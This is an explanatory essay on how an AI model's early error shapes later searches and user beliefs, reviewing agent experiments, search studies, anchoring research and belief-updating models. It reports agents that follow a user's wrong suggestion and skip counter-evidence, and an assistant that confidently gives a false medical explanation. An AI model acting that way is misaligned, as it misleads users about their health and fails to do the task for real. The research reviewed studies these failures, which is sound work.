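To test this in agents, Xiao and Yu wrote questions that take four documents to answer, such as which organisation the curator of a fictional event founded. Other documents form a false trail that doesn't lead to the answer. Before the agent started, the researchers filled its history with up to ten searches along the false trail, as though the agent had made them. They recorded whether it *switched*, meaning that at least one of its own searches returned mostly documents from the trail that does lead to the answer.

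A long history might get in the way just by being long, so the researchers also tried ten searches of matching length through irrelevant documents. If $p_0$, $p_N$ and $p_D$ are the switch rates after no history, the neutral history and the dead-end history, the total drop splits into two parts:

$$p_0 - p_D = (p_0 - p_N) + (p_N - p_D).$$

The first part is the effect of length and the second is the effect of content. Qwen3-Next switched in 100% of runs with no history, 87% after the neutral one and 23.5% after the dead end. Of its 76.5-point drop, 13 points came from length and 63.5 from content. Seven other models dropped by 3.6 to 17.4 points, all from content, and MiniMax M2.5 didn't drop at all. (Fable 5 missed this test because its safety filter blocked the fabricated histories.)

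Describing the earlier searches as a previous assistant's notes instead of the agent's own work made no detectable difference. This need not conflict with the blind spot that Tsui found for a model's own errors, because both descriptions reached the agent as text in the user's message and only the label changed.

In a looser version of the experiment, the agents did all the work themselves. The researchers rigged the first five searches to favour the false trail, then let the search tool work normally. Many agents never made a sixth search. Qwen3-Next made one in only 25 of 200 runs, but found the useful route in 24 of those. Opus 5 almost always kept searching and found the route in 85% of its runs. Some of the agents that fell short may have run out of tool calls, since searching and opening documents shared a limit of twelve. Still, when Qwen3-Next missed the route, it was clearly because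 it seldom got as far as a sixth search.

### When the user suggests the wrong answer

Once the man believes the assistant, he supplies the hypothesis himself. The third experiment resembles that situation. The user asks a question, names the wrong person as the likely answer, and asks the agent to check. Three documents support each candidate. Those for the right answer are first-hand records from the time, while those for the wrong answer were written later, so a careful reader has grounds to choose between them.

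In the table, the first figure in each pair is the rate without a suggestion and the second is the rate with the wrong suggestion. "Counter-evidence" means documents that support the right answer.

| Model | Search returned counter-evidence | Agent opened it | Wrong answer after opening it | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 76.0% → 20.5% | 75.5% → 20.5% | 19% → 12% | 43.5 points |
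| GPT-5.6 Sol | 75.5% → 34.5% | 75.5% → 33.0% | 1% → 0% | 42.0 points |
| Qwen3-Next | 75.5% → 66.0% | 58.0% → 25.5% | 2% → 6% | 34.0 points |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 75.5% → 75.0% | 74.5% → 67.5% | 23% → 45% | 21.5 points |
| GLM-5 | 75.5% → 75.3% | 75.5% → 73.7% | 1% → 25% | 21.2 points |
| Opus 5 | 77.0% → 79.0% | 76.5% → 77.0% | 0% → 0% | none detected |

Haiku 4.5 lost 15.2 points, mostly after opening the right documents. The two Sonnet models had no detectable loss. The researchers excluded Fable 5 because it had missing answers.

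Luna fails at retrieval. The wrong candidate's name appeared in 14% of its queries without a suggestion and 79% with one. The search tool matches keywords, so those queries mostly returned documents that favour the wrong candidate. Xiao and Yu can't tell whether Luna preferred confirming evidence or copied a name from the user's message. Either way, the search didn't return the opposing documents. Qwen3-Next usually had them in its results but didn't open them. MiniMax usually opened them but then gave the wrong answer nearly half the time.

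Following the user's lead can help. When the user suggested the right person, accuracy rose by 2 to 30.5 points, and Luna gained the most.

The researchers also asked agents to state a hypothesis of their own before searching, which had little effect on most models. This is weak evidence that an assistant's own early errors are harmless, because a model has no basis for guessing facts about an invented world, and its guess would rarely match the wrong candidate in the documents. A search could more easily seem to confirm a model's false belief about lisinopril, because the web contains plenty of pages about allergic coughs.

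### Telling agents to look for counter-evidence

Xiao and Yu then tried two instructions on six of the models, again with the user suggesting the wrong answer. One told the agent to search for evidence against its leading hypothesis before answering. The other told it to read at least one source for each candidate it had seen.

The first instruction helped the models whose searches had been the problem. Luna opened counter-evidence 34 points more often and became 30 points more accurate, and Sol rose by about 40 points on both measures. The second instruction helped these two models roughly half as much, presumably because an agent that has searched only for the wrong name may not have seen the other candidate yet.

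A model's accuracy didn't always rise or fall with how often it opened counter-evidence. Under the first instruction, GLM-5 gained 30 points in accuracy while opening counter-evidence only 1.5 points more often. It was already opening the right documents, so the instruction probably changed how it used them. MiniMax M2.5 opened counter-evidence 7 points more often but became 10.5 points less accurate.

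More reading helps little if a model misjudges what it reads. The instruction might also backfire. Every candidate in these worlds has three documents supporting it, so an agent that leans towards the right answer will find evidence against it if it looks. The study didn't test that explanation and reports all its results on instructions as exploratory.

These worlds are also very different from the web. The typical document is 17 or 18 words long, and the agents had between 3 and 12 tool calls. The snippets often revealed a document's claim, so an agent could have seen opposing evidence without opening the document. A real page about chronic coughs is likely to discuss allergies and ACE inhibitors together, so even a badly aimed query could turn up the correction. I trust the study more as evidence of where particular models fail than of how often an ordinary search goes wrong.

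### Searching for what one already believes

People also build their beliefs into their queries. *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports 21 studies with 9,906 participants on how this happens and how it affects those beliefs. When looking into caffeine and health, one participant in the research typed "caffeine negative effects" and others typed "benefits of caffeine", according to Scientific American's *How You Search the Internet Can Reinforce Your Beliefs*.

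In the first study, 768 people rated their beliefs on six topics, including caffeine, nuclear energy and future gas prices, and wrote a search term for each. A rater who didn't know the hypothesis judged which way each term leaned. Depending on the topic, between 9% and 34% of the terms were one-sided, and these tended to match the beliefs of the people who wrote them. The correlations between beliefs and search terms were weak, from 0.13 to 0.24. The correlation was stronger, at 0.34, when another 713 people picked a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about. Only 8% of that group said they had chosen their words to confirm what they believed, so the habit seems to be mostly unintentional.

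To test how one-sided results affect beliefs, the researchers assigned search terms at random. Some people googled "nuclear energy is good" and others "nuclear energy is bad", with similar pairs for the other topics. Afterwards, beliefs differed in the direction of the assigned term on all six topics, by 0.29 to 1.39 standard deviations. When a separate group saw identical results under different search terms, their beliefs didn't differ, so the results caused the change, not the wording alone. Answers from ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, also moved people's beliefs, by about half a standard deviation on gas prices, crime and nuclear energy, even though the answers acknowledged the opposing view.

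The effect also appeared in a small real decision. Among 346 students in the Netherlands, 52% of those who had searched for the benefits of caffeine chose a caffeinated energy drink to take home, compared with 36% of those who had searched for its risks.

These steps form a loop in which a belief shapes the query, the query shapes the results, and the results preserve the belief. One study measured this loop by having half of 751 participants search for caffeine in their own words and the rest use the term "caffeine health benefits and risks". A one-point difference in belief beforehand predicted a difference of 0.64 points afterwards in the first group and 0.55 in the second, so broader searching weakened the influence of the earlier belief only slightly. The part of the effect that came through the slant of people's own queries was only 0.045. Most of the effect came from something else,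 perhaps what people already knew or how they read the results.

In a small study of 130 people, a second search didn't make up for a narrow first one. Final beliefs correlated with initial ones at 0.73 after two searches and 0.58 after one, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Asking people before they searched to imagine the results of the opposite query worked better. It roughly halved the gap in belief between people assigned the two opposing search terms, from 1.67 to 0.87 points on a seven-point scale.

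### Giving broader answers

Leung and Urminsky also built a search engine that could ignore what people typed. In one experiment, 770 people looked into how thinking abilities change with age. Some saw results for their own query, while others, without knowing it, saw a balanced set. Those who saw the balanced set had more positive beliefs about ageing on average (3.88 against 3.28). In a smaller study on caffeine, alternating between results for the person's own query and results for a broad one also shifted beliefs.

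The same approach worked with a chatbot. The researchers had ChatGPT answer 793 people's own questions about age and mental ability, telling it either to give the most relevant answer or to cover several perspectives in about the same number of words. People who got the broad answer had more positive beliefs afterward (3.98 versus 3.40). In all these experiments, people found the broader material just as useful and relevant as the narrower material.

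However, the experiments measured whether beliefs changed, not whether they became more accurate, and a more positive view of ageing is not necessarily a truer one. Leung and Urminsky accept that broader results can confuse someone who wants a single fact, and can expose some users to more misinformation. They expect the effect mainly when people's beliefs influence how they word their queries, the search tool's results depend on that wording, and the beliefs are open to change. The man with the cough seems to meet all three conditions. Unlike the participants, who already held their beliefs, he got his from an assistant a minute earlier, so it might be easier to change.

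### Do people stop looking?

Google shows AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, on many of its results pages. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, analysed the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. People ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with a summary and 16% of visits to pages without one. They clicked an ordinary result in 8% of visits with a summary and 15% of visits without one. They clicked a source cited in the summary in about 1% of visits with a summary. The differences remained after the researchers controlled for the type of query and each person's habits. But questions that trigger a summary may be easier to settle in ways these controls don't capture, and the study counted a session as over if someone left the browser for just five seconds.

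*Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) gives firmer evidence from a randomised experiment. For two weeks in early 2026, participants used a browser extension that hid Google's AI summaries for some of them. On searches that would have triggered a summary, hiding it raised clicks to outside websites from 0.38 to 0.61 per search and cut the share of searches with no such click from 72% to 54%. In a later account of the experiment, Agarwal and Sen add that people who clicked through spent about as long on the pages whether or not the summaries were hidden.

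The summaries made people open fewer pages but didn't change how many searches they made, which lowers $o$ and leaves $s$ roughly the same. People reported being just as satisfied without the summaries.

The evidence is weaker for chatbots. *The New Shape of Search* (Iannelli and Ai, 2026), a study by employees of the vendor Scrunch AI, tracked a panel of users in the United States and Great Britain in February 2026. About 34% of sessions with an assistant included no other web activity, compared with 19.5% of the same users' sessions with a search engine. The share for assistants was 51% in the United States and 21% in Great Britain, so the combined figure is not very informative. People may also take different questions to an assistant than to a search engine. Many had already been reading elsewhere, since visits to web pages came before the first message to the assistant more often than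 after the last one.

Users seldom check the sources that chatbots cite. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), people hovered over or clicked on references less than 25% of the time on every system tested. ChatGPT had the highest rates, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. Satisfaction was high for most systems.

*Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026) tested search tools for live events and found that searches took longer and had worse outcomes when a chat replaced the usual filters. Offering chat alongside the filters had almost no downside for users. Some people searched only the part of the catalogue they already had in mind when all they had was a blank box to type in.

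Stopping early is often fine. In *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (Hwang, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026), trained judges at Microsoft reviewed recordings of search sessions and rated 53% of the queries that ended without a click as successful. The sample deliberately included many difficult sessions, so the usual rate may be higher. But the judges inferred success from behaviour such as scrolling and rephrasing, without asking the users, so someone who believed a false answer and left contented would look like a success.

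Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) avoided that problem in *The Decision to Verify* by controlling whether the first answer was right. They gave 199 people six factual questions and a chatbot based on GPT-4.1 whose first answer was wrong for half the questions. A browser extension recorded which pages people visited. Some participants checked every answer and others checked none, and whether they checked depended more on their general trust in chatbots than on the particular answer. Only 1% of the ordinary web pages they visited came from links the chatbot supplied.

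Consulting another AI source was associated with higher accuracy, but searching the web was not. The web search result is weaker evidence than it seems, because Yazan and colleagues chose each wrong answer from the most common misleading claims in the search results. A participant who checked a wrong answer online was therefore quite likely to find the same mistake.

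## Anchoring, primacy and recency in users' beliefs

Suppose the man with the cough does open a page explaining that lisinopril can cause a cough months after the first dose. He now has two contradictory claims, and he encountered the false one first. Psychologists have found that first impressions sometimes have more influence, but in much of their research later evidence has more.

*Anchoring* is people's tendency to keep their judgments too close to the first value or answer they encountered. A *primacy effect* occurs when people give evidence more weight because it came earlier, and a *recency effect* occurs when they give it more weight because it came later.

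### Anchoring on a number

The classic demonstration of anchoring is in Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment Under Uncertainty* (1973). They spun a wheel of fortune in front of each person to produce a number between 0 and 100. The person said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than that number, then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people whose starting number was 10 and 45% among those whose starting number was 65. Rewarding accuracy didn't reduce the effect.

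People can also supply their own anchor. Tversky and Kahneman gave school students five seconds to estimate a product. One group saw 1 × 2 × 3 × ... × 8, and the other saw the same numbers in descending order. The median estimate was 512 for the ascending order and 2,250 for the descending order, and the right answer is 40,320. The students presumably multiplied the first few numbers and then adjusted upwards too little.

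Anchoring has held up well in later research, which found it in general-knowledge questions, judgments of one's own abilities and predictions of future performance. But most of this work concerns numbers. *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), the version of the report published in *Science*, describes adjustment from an anchor as something people usually do in numerical prediction, when a relevant value is available. In the cough session, the man asks how long to try the allergy tablets. If the assistant answers six weeks, his own estimate could stay close to that even after he reads a page that recommends two. Whether he keeps believing he has an allergy is a different question, because "allergy" isn't a value he can adjust up or down.

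But the way a researcher asks him to put a number on his confidence in the allergy can create an anchor. For 24 quantities, such as the distance from New Delhi to Peking, Tversky and Kahneman had one group name a figure that they were 90% sure lay above the true value, or 90% sure lay below it, which is equivalent to odds of 9 to 1. A second group saw the median figures and stated the odds themselves. Their median answer was only 3 to 1, perhaps because they started from even odds and didn't adjust far enough. Anyone who measures a user's confidence at the end of a session has to choose between questions like these, and the choice could change the result.

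### Primacy and recency in experiments

In *Number averaging behavior* (1970), people saw a series of numbers one at a time and guessed the average at the end. The early numbers influenced their guesses more than the later ones. Experiments in which people formed an impression of someone from a list of personality traits had given similar results.

Later evidence can outweigh earlier evidence. *Order as a Form of Persuasion* (2022) describes a mock trial in which some jurors heard all the evidence for guilt first. Halfway through, they leaned strongly towards conviction. After they had heard the evidence on the other side, 32% of them voted to convict, compared with 40% of jurors who heard a balanced mixture throughout. The researchers had wrongly expected the early leaning to grow as the trial went on.

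Studies of how people judge cause and effect also have conflicting results. *Primacy in causal strength judgments* describes an experiment in which people judged how well a symptom predicted a disease. The symptom predicted the disease well in half of the cases and poorly in the other half. People rated the connection as stronger when the half that supported it came last, which is a recency effect. Another study, in which people judged how closely two things varied together, found primacy.

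### The belief-adjustment model

The psychologists Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn tried to explain these mixed results with their *belief-adjustment model*. When people give a probability after each piece of information, as Adelman, Bresnick and colleagues, in *Information Order Effects on Expert Judgment*, summarise it, they anchor on their current belief and adjust it according to how strongly the new information confirms or contradicts it. The new belief is the old belief plus a weight times the evidence:

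$$S_k = S_{k-1} + w_k\, s_k.$$

Here $S_{k-1}$ is the person's belief in a claim before item $k$, on a scale from 0 to 1, and $s_k$ is the strength of the item, from −1 for strong evidence against the claim to 1 for strong evidence in its favour. The weight depends on the old belief:

$$w_k = \begin{cases} \alpha\, S_{k-1} & \text{if the evidence is negative,} \\ \beta\,(1 - S_{k-1}) & \text{if the evidence is positive.} \end{cases}$$

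The constant $\alpha$ measures how sensitive the person is to negative evidence, and $\beta$ measures how sensitive they are to positive evidence. The stronger a belief already is, the more a piece of negative evidence lowers it and the less a piece of positive evidence raises it. *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment* (Ibrahim and Shehata, 1993) describes this as a contrast or surprise effect.

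In this example, the man starts undecided about the claim that he has an allergy, with a belief of 0.5. The assistant's false reply supports the claim with a strength of 0.6, the page about lisinopril opposes it with the same strength, and both constants are 1. If the false reply comes first, his belief rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8 and then falls to 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.32. If the page comes first, his belief falls to 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.2 and then rises to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.68. In both orders, his final belief leans towards the item he read last.

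The size of the gap has a simple formula. Write $p$ for the strength of the supporting item and $n$ for the strength of the opposing one. With both constants at 1, the final belief is

$$S_0(1-p)(1-n) + p(1-n)$$

when the supporting item comes first and

$$S_0(1-p)(1-n) + p$$

when it comes last. The difference is $pn$, which is 0.36 here, and it doesn't depend on the starting belief $S_0$. So recency should be large when both items are strong and negligible when either is weak. When both items support the claim, with strengths $p_1$ and $p_2$, the remaining doubt is $(1-S_0)(1-p_1)(1-p_2)$, which is the same in either order.

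Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities, the order of the evidence does not affect the final belief if each item has a fixed strength. An item that moves an undecided person from a probability of 0.5 to 0.8 multiplies the odds by four, and an equally strong opposing item divides them by four, so the person ends at 0.5 in either order.

The contrast is greater over a whole session. In four later replies about antihistamines or dust mites, the assistant treats the allergy as settled. Suppose the man takes each reply as weak support for it, with a strength of 0.2.

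| Order in which he meets the evidence | Belief-adjustment model | Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|
| False reply, then the page | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| The page, then the false reply | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| False reply, four weak supports, then the page | 0.37 | 0.84 |
| The page, false reply, then four weak supports | 0.87 | 0.84 |

In the third row, the error is still easy to correct after four turns of mistaken support, because a single good page lowers his belief from 0.92 to 0.37. If he never sees the page, his belief stays at 0.92. On this model, the main danger of an early error is that the user doesn't see the correction.

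The Bayesian figures in the last two rows are calculated as if the four later replies were separate pieces of evidence, but all four rest on the first reply. A careful reasoner would give the later four no weight and end at 0.5.

The model's figure of 0.37 looks too optimistic for a different reason. With $\alpha$ at 1, an opposing item of strength 0.6 always leaves the belief at 0.4 or lower, however much support came before it. But a doctor with ten good reasons for a diagnosis wouldn't abandon it over one web page. A lower $\alpha$ makes the model less extreme. An earlier version, in *A Theory of Diagnostic Inference* (Einhorn and Hogarth, 1983), allowed for the same thing by setting the weight of a rival explanation equal to the current belief raised to a power. A power above 1 describes someone who gives too little weight to evidence against the current explanation.

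Einhorn and Hogarth tested that version on a task much like the man's. People rated how likely an explanation was, then rated it again after hearing each of two rival explanations. Einhorn and Hogarth used the first two ratings to estimate the power and predict the third. The prediction was off by only 0.02 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Auditors, whose work involves weighing conflicting evidence, also showed recency effects. Tubbs, Messier and Knechel (1990), in *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process*, ran four experiments with 251 auditors. Order made no significant difference when all the evidence pointed the same way, but when the evidence was mixed, later items had more influence. In one of the two experiments with mixed evidence, this recency effect appeared only when auditors gave a judgment after each item. In the other, it also appeared when they gave a single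 judgment at the end.

A later paper, *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (Tubbs, Gaeth and colleagues, 1993), found larger recency effects when two conflicting items of evidence were further apart in value, as the formula $pn$ implies. Training people to understand the task and assess the evidence didn't remove the effect. But when the same people judged the evidence in both orders, the distance between the items also mattered for evidence that all pointed the same way, which the model doesn't predict.

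### When the first item should win

The model predicts recency in some conditions and primacy in others.

| Situation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| All the evidence points the same way | No order effect |
| Mixed evidence, with a judgment after each item | Recency |
| Mixed evidence in a short, simple task, with one judgment at the end | Primacy |
| Mixed evidence in a complex task, with one judgment at the end | Recency |

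Someone who judges only at the end can anchor on the first item and make a single adjustment for everything after it, which favours the first item. In a complex task, this strains memory. According to Qiao and Lagnado's account of the model in *Speak Last and Step-by-Step*, people then update as they go instead, which again favours the latest items.

*Adaptation to recent outcomes attenuates the lasting effect of initial experience* applies the model to risky choices and notes that the length of the series matters too. One plausible reason is fatigue. If the man is tired and gives the second item only half its normal weight, he ends at 0.56 when the false reply comes first and 0.44 when the page does, so the first item now has more influence. In this example, that happens whenever the second item gets less than 62.5% of its normal weight.

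Qiao and Lagnado directly compared the two ways of judging. They gave 159 people a criminal case with four pieces of evidence from each side. Some people gave a probability of guilt after every piece, and others only after each complete set of four. In the piece-by-piece group, the average final estimate was 67% when the prosecution came last and 48% when the defence did. In the other group, order made no detectable difference. The model had predicted recency there too, because a criminal case is complex. Qiao and Lagnado suggest that people who see the evidence together build a single story from it, and that the order matters less once the story makes sense.

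In a second experiment, 93 participants judged the first side's evidence piece by piece and the other side's all at once, and the order effect disappeared. The recency effect in the first experiment therefore seems to have depended on participants judging the later evidence one piece at a time.

The study also compared people's answers with what Bayes' rule would give, using their own ratings of how likely each piece of evidence was if the defendant was guilty or innocent. The answers in the piece-by-piece group mostly agreed with the rule. Since Bayes' rule ignores order when the strength of the evidence is fixed, the same evidence may have seemed stronger or weaker depending on when people met it. (Small samples could also hide some departures from the rule.)

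A chat session probably resembles the piece-by-piece condition. Nobody asks the man for a probability after each reply, but his next question shows that he has reached a view. He wouldn't ask which allergy tablets cause less drowsiness if he were still unsure whether he had an allergy. Piece-by-piece judgement favours recency, so a clear correction at turn four should have a good chance of changing his mind. A user who skims several answers and decides at the end is closer to the other condition, where the order may not matter.

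*Opinion Dynamics with Confirmation Bias* (2014) reports that recency gives way to primacy in experiments with a long enough delay. A man who accepts a correction from "allergy" to "lisinopril" might therefore remember "allergy" better a month later. The same paper presents a mathematical model in which people favour opinions close to their own, and recency still occurs. So a bias towards one's existing view doesn't guarantee that the first view has the most influence.

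Theories disagree about how confidence affects a person's response to contrary evidence. The belief-adjustment model predicts that such evidence weakens a strong belief more than a weak one, while theories of *belief perseverance* predict that a confident person will keep the belief. Both could be right for different people, or for the same person at different levels of confidence. Much also depends on whether the person sees the new evidence as contrary.

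A single equation can express either tendency. Let $L_t$ be the logarithm of a person's odds on a claim after item $t$, and let $e_t$ be the strength of that item on the same scale. Then

$$L_t = \gamma L_{t-1} + e_t.$$

When $\gamma$ is 1, this is Bayes' rule and the order doesn't matter. When $\gamma$ is below 1, old evidence fades at every step, so an item from four turns ago keeps only 66% of its influence if $\gamma$ is 0.9. When $\gamma$ is 1.1, the same item has 146% of its original influence. *The effects of base rate neglect on sequential belief updating* tested for fading by having people watch coloured beads come out of a hidden box and estimate which box it was. In two online experiments, recent beads influenced people's estimates more than early ones did, which fits a $\gamma$ below 1. However, the beads had no bearing on anyone's health or pride, and a belief about one's own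 cough might fade less.

### A summary at the top of the page

The order of information can affect people who search for health advice. *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases* (2018) describes an experiment in which the standard version of a health search tool produced an order effect, and a version that rearranged the documents to counteract the effect eliminated it.

Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, tested the effect of an AI-written summary's position by showing 2,004 people mock search results pages about four debated health topics. Some pages had no summary. The others had one that stressed either the benefits or the harms, placed at the top or in the middle of the page.

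Including a summary moved people's attitudes towards the view it expressed by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Placing it at the top instead of the middle had a smaller effect, adding 0.10 standard deviations for summaries about benefits and 0.17 for those about harms. Only the effect for harms was statistically significant on its own. Placement had no detectable effect on what people intended to do or which policies they supported.

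Xu and colleagues expected a summary at the top to influence people through anchoring, but people may also notice it more often and read it more carefully. The study's design can't separate these explanations. Summaries about benefits also changed attitudes more among people less familiar with the topic. This is relevant to the cough session, because a man who has never heard of ACE inhibitors knows little that he could use to question the first answer.

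Everyone in the experiment also got the rest of the page at the same moment. In a chat, the first reply usually appears alone, and the user sees competing information only by asking for it or looking elsewhere.

### Detail and confidence

A wrong first answer can come with little support or a lot. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) varied how much supporting detail an AI reply contained and how confident it sounded. Each of the 304 American participants judged 24 statements, half of them factual claims and half opinions. They used a slider to rate how strongly they believed or agreed with each statement, before and after reading the reply. They couldn't set the slider to 50%, so they had to take a side.

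The researchers recorded whether people changed sides (a *belief switch*) and how far they moved a slider towards or away from the reply (a *belief shift*). Detailed replies with a moderately confident tone changed beliefs the most. Very confident replies also moved the slider, but they made fewer people change sides.

An error stated in a measured tone, with sources and figures, may mislead a user more than one presented as proven beyond doubt, because such certainty can make the user suspicious. In the cough session, the assistant's false detail about timing may do more to make the user rule out the tablet as the cause than a blunt statement that the cough is an allergy.

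People also moved away from the AI's position surprisingly often. In many of these cases they had misunderstood which side the reply took, and it happened more when the reply sounded unsure. An evaluator who looks only at the reply could therefore misjudge what the user took from it.

Participants in this experiment stated their own belief before they saw the reply, so the reply was the later piece of evidence. They saw only one reply per statement. The results show what makes an answer persuasive, but not whether participants would still believe it after a correction three turns later.

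### Staying close to the machine's answer

Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, studied people who see an AI's prediction and then make the final decision themselves. Their model extends Bayes' rule with separate weights for the facts of the case, the AI's output and the person's prior belief. For a decision between two options, with $D$ for the facts and $f$ for the AI's output, the odds are

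$$\left(\frac{P(D \mid 1)}{P(D \mid 0)}\right)^{\alpha} \left(\frac{P(f \mid 1)}{P(f \mid 0)}\right)^{\beta} \left(\frac{P(1)}{P(0)}\right)^{\gamma}.$$

These constants are unrelated to the $\alpha$ and $\beta$ in the belief-adjustment model, though $\gamma$ plays the same part as in the equation for fading evidence. For a rational person, all three equal 1. Anchoring on the AI means $\beta$ is above 1, and confirmation bias means $\gamma$ is above 1. If the AI's output favours an option by 3 to 1, a person with a $\beta$ of 2 treats it as 9 to 1.

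A user who keeps repeating the assistant's first answer may be giving that answer too much weight, or may have believed it all along. The model separates these two cases, which look the same to an observer. The first can also turn into the second during a session. If the user gives too much weight to the assistant's reply at turn one, the resulting belief is his prior by turn two.

Rastogi and colleagues suspected that people stay near an anchor because moving away takes effort, so they tested whether extra time would reduce anchoring. In trials designed to reveal anchoring, people with more time agreed with the AI less often. In a second experiment, the researchers gave people more time when the AI had low confidence, and told them about that confidence. This helped people reject wrong predictions made with low confidence, but overall performance was about the same as with other ways of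 dividing the time.

That remedy depends on the AI detecting when it might be wrong. The assistant in the cough session had high confidence in its answer, so a rule that reserves extra time for uncertain answers would not have given that answer any.

### When people see a mistake early

An early error can also affect how much the user trusts the assistant. A user who notices the error may be more careful with everything that follows.

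Nourani, King and Ragan (2020), in *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, tested this with pictures of insects and spiders. Some of the 116 participants had studied entomology for at least a year, and the others knew little about it. Everyone reviewed the same 40 pictures with labels that supposedly came from an AI system. The labels were right for 19 pictures and wrong for 21. Half the participants saw all the correct labels first, and the rest saw all the wrong ones first. All participants rated their trust after every five pictures.

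Experts who saw the wrong labels first trusted the system less, on average, than any other group. Experts who saw the correct labels first adjusted their trust most as the mistakes appeared. Novices trusted the system highly in both conditions because they often couldn't tell that a label was wrong.

So an early error protects people only if they can recognise it. If the assistant had told the man that lisinopril is an antibiotic, he might have checked the packet and become suspicious of its other claims. But he has no such way to check a false statement about how soon a cough can begin.

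This protection has a drawback, because the experts who saw the errors first still distrusted the system once it was giving them correct labels. A user who dismisses an assistant after one obvious mistake may ignore a good answer later, including a correction.

Other research has found smaller effects. Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025), in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*, ran two experiments with 713 people in total. Participants looked at blurred photographs with a box that was supposed to mark a face, and had six seconds to confirm the box or move it. The system that placed the boxes was fictitious, so the researchers could control its mistakes.

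In the single-session experiment, the system's boxes were right 60% of the time overall for every group. Accuracy rose from 40% in the first half to 80% in the second for one group, fell from 80% to 40% for another, and stayed the same for a third. The order had a small effect on how closely people's boxes matched the system's, but no effect on how accurate or trustworthy they said the system was. In the other experiment, people completed two sessions and believed that developers had updated the system in between, and the order had no significant effect on agreement. People's corrections were of high quality throughout, and order had only small and inconsistent effects on them.

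Pesenti and colleagues note that earlier studies conflict. In a 2021 study, people who first saw the system behave correctly relied on it too much and made more mistakes themselves, while people who first saw it make errors underestimated it. In a 2020 study, the order of good and bad sessions had no effect on trust, but correcting the system lowered trust overall.

Differences between the tasks may explain some of the disagreement. Most people can find a face in a blurred photograph, so they can judge each box without relying on the system's record. A novice trying to identify a butterfly has to trust the label or guess. People asking health questions are usually in a similar position to the novice.

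The photographs are also independent, so a misplaced box on the third doesn't cause an error on the fourth, whereas the later turns of a session build on the first answer.

None of these experiments randomised whether the first answer in a real multi-turn session was right and then tracked the user's belief to the end. The study by Yazan and colleagues comes closest. It controlled whether a chatbot's first answer was right, but didn't measure how the user's belief changed from turn to turn.

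That missing experiment matters because studies of order change only the sequence of the evidence, while a real first answer also changes which evidence the user goes on to find.

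## Why later evidence may not correct a wrong belief

By turn five, the allergy tablets haven't worked for the man with the cough, which should count against an allergy. But he asks what people take when the tablets fail, as though the failure meant his allergy was stubborn. The belief-adjustment model predicts that contrary evidence will weaken a strong belief more than a weak one, but that only helps someone who recognises the evidence as contrary.

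The user may misread the evidence, as the man does here, or the assistant may slant the evidence towards the user's opinion before the user sees it. The mathematics of the two failures is almost the same.

### A model of misreading

*Confirmatory bias* is the habit of reading new evidence as support for what one already believes. Rabin and Schrag modelled it in *First Impressions Matter* (1999). A person starts undecided and wants to know which of two hypotheses, A or B, is true. Signals arrive one at a time, and each independently points to the truth with probability $\theta > 1/2$. Once the person leans towards a hypothesis, he misreads each signal against it as support with probability $q$, but always reads supporting signals correctly. He doesn't know about his bias, so he applies Bayes' rule to the signals he thinks he saw.

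Suppose he leans towards the wrong hypothesis. A signal can seem to support it because the signal really is misleading, or because he has misread a good one. The chance that the next signal seems to support his error is therefore

$$\theta^* = (1-\theta) + q\theta.$$

If 75% of signals are accurate ($\theta = 0.75$) and he reads them without bias, 25% will seem to support his wrong belief. If he misreads half of the conflicting signals ($q = 0.5$), that rises to 62.5%, so his error seems to gain support more often than it loses it. If he misreads all of them ($q = 1$), he never abandons the belief he formed from the first signal.

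Now suppose he has counted four signals for A and three for B, still with $\theta = 0.75$. Three on each side cancel out, and the remaining signal leads him to put the odds on A at 3 to 1. If $q$ is 0.95, an observer who knows about the bias and the two totals, but not the order of the signals, would consider B more likely, with odds on A of only 0.63 to 1.

The reason is that his two counts don't deserve equal weight. If he has favoured A since the first signal, he would have kept seeing support for A almost regardless of what arrived, so the observer learns very little from the later signals in its favour. The three signals for B must be real, because he never mistakes a supporting signal for a conflicting one. A count of five to two misleads him even more, because he then believes the odds are 27 to 1 when they are actually 0.62 to 1.

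Such cases are rare, because someone this biased hardly ever notices so much conflicting evidence. After seven signals, the chance of a count mixed enough to leave him probably wrong is slightly more than 0.5%. Wrong beliefs of this kind are much more common when a milder bias is combined with weaker evidence. With $\theta = 0.6$ and $q = 0.5$, there is about a 27% chance that after 50 signals he holds a belief the observer would consider probably wrong, and about a 3% chance that the observer would be at least 90% sure of the opposite hypothesis.

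The order of the signals matters too. If $\theta = 0.75$ and $q = 0.5$, a person who counts three signals for A and two for B believes the odds for A are 3 to 1, whatever order the signals came in. If the three for A came first, Rabin and Schrag's formula gives true odds of about 0.65 to 1. If the two for B came first, the true odds are about 6.4 to 1, because the evidence for A had to overcome a bias against it. So someone who has recently abandoned an error tends to be less sure of the new belief than he should be, and this may happen to the man if he comes to favor lisinopril.

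### The cost of a wrong first signal

We can also use the model to calculate how much an early error matters. The table compares two copies of the man who differ only in whether the first signal was right or wrong. It gives the chance that each copy favours the wrong hypothesis later, with $\theta = 0.75$.

| First signal | No misreading, after four more signals | Half misread, after four more signals | Half misread, in the very long run |
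|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 26% | 64% | 48% |
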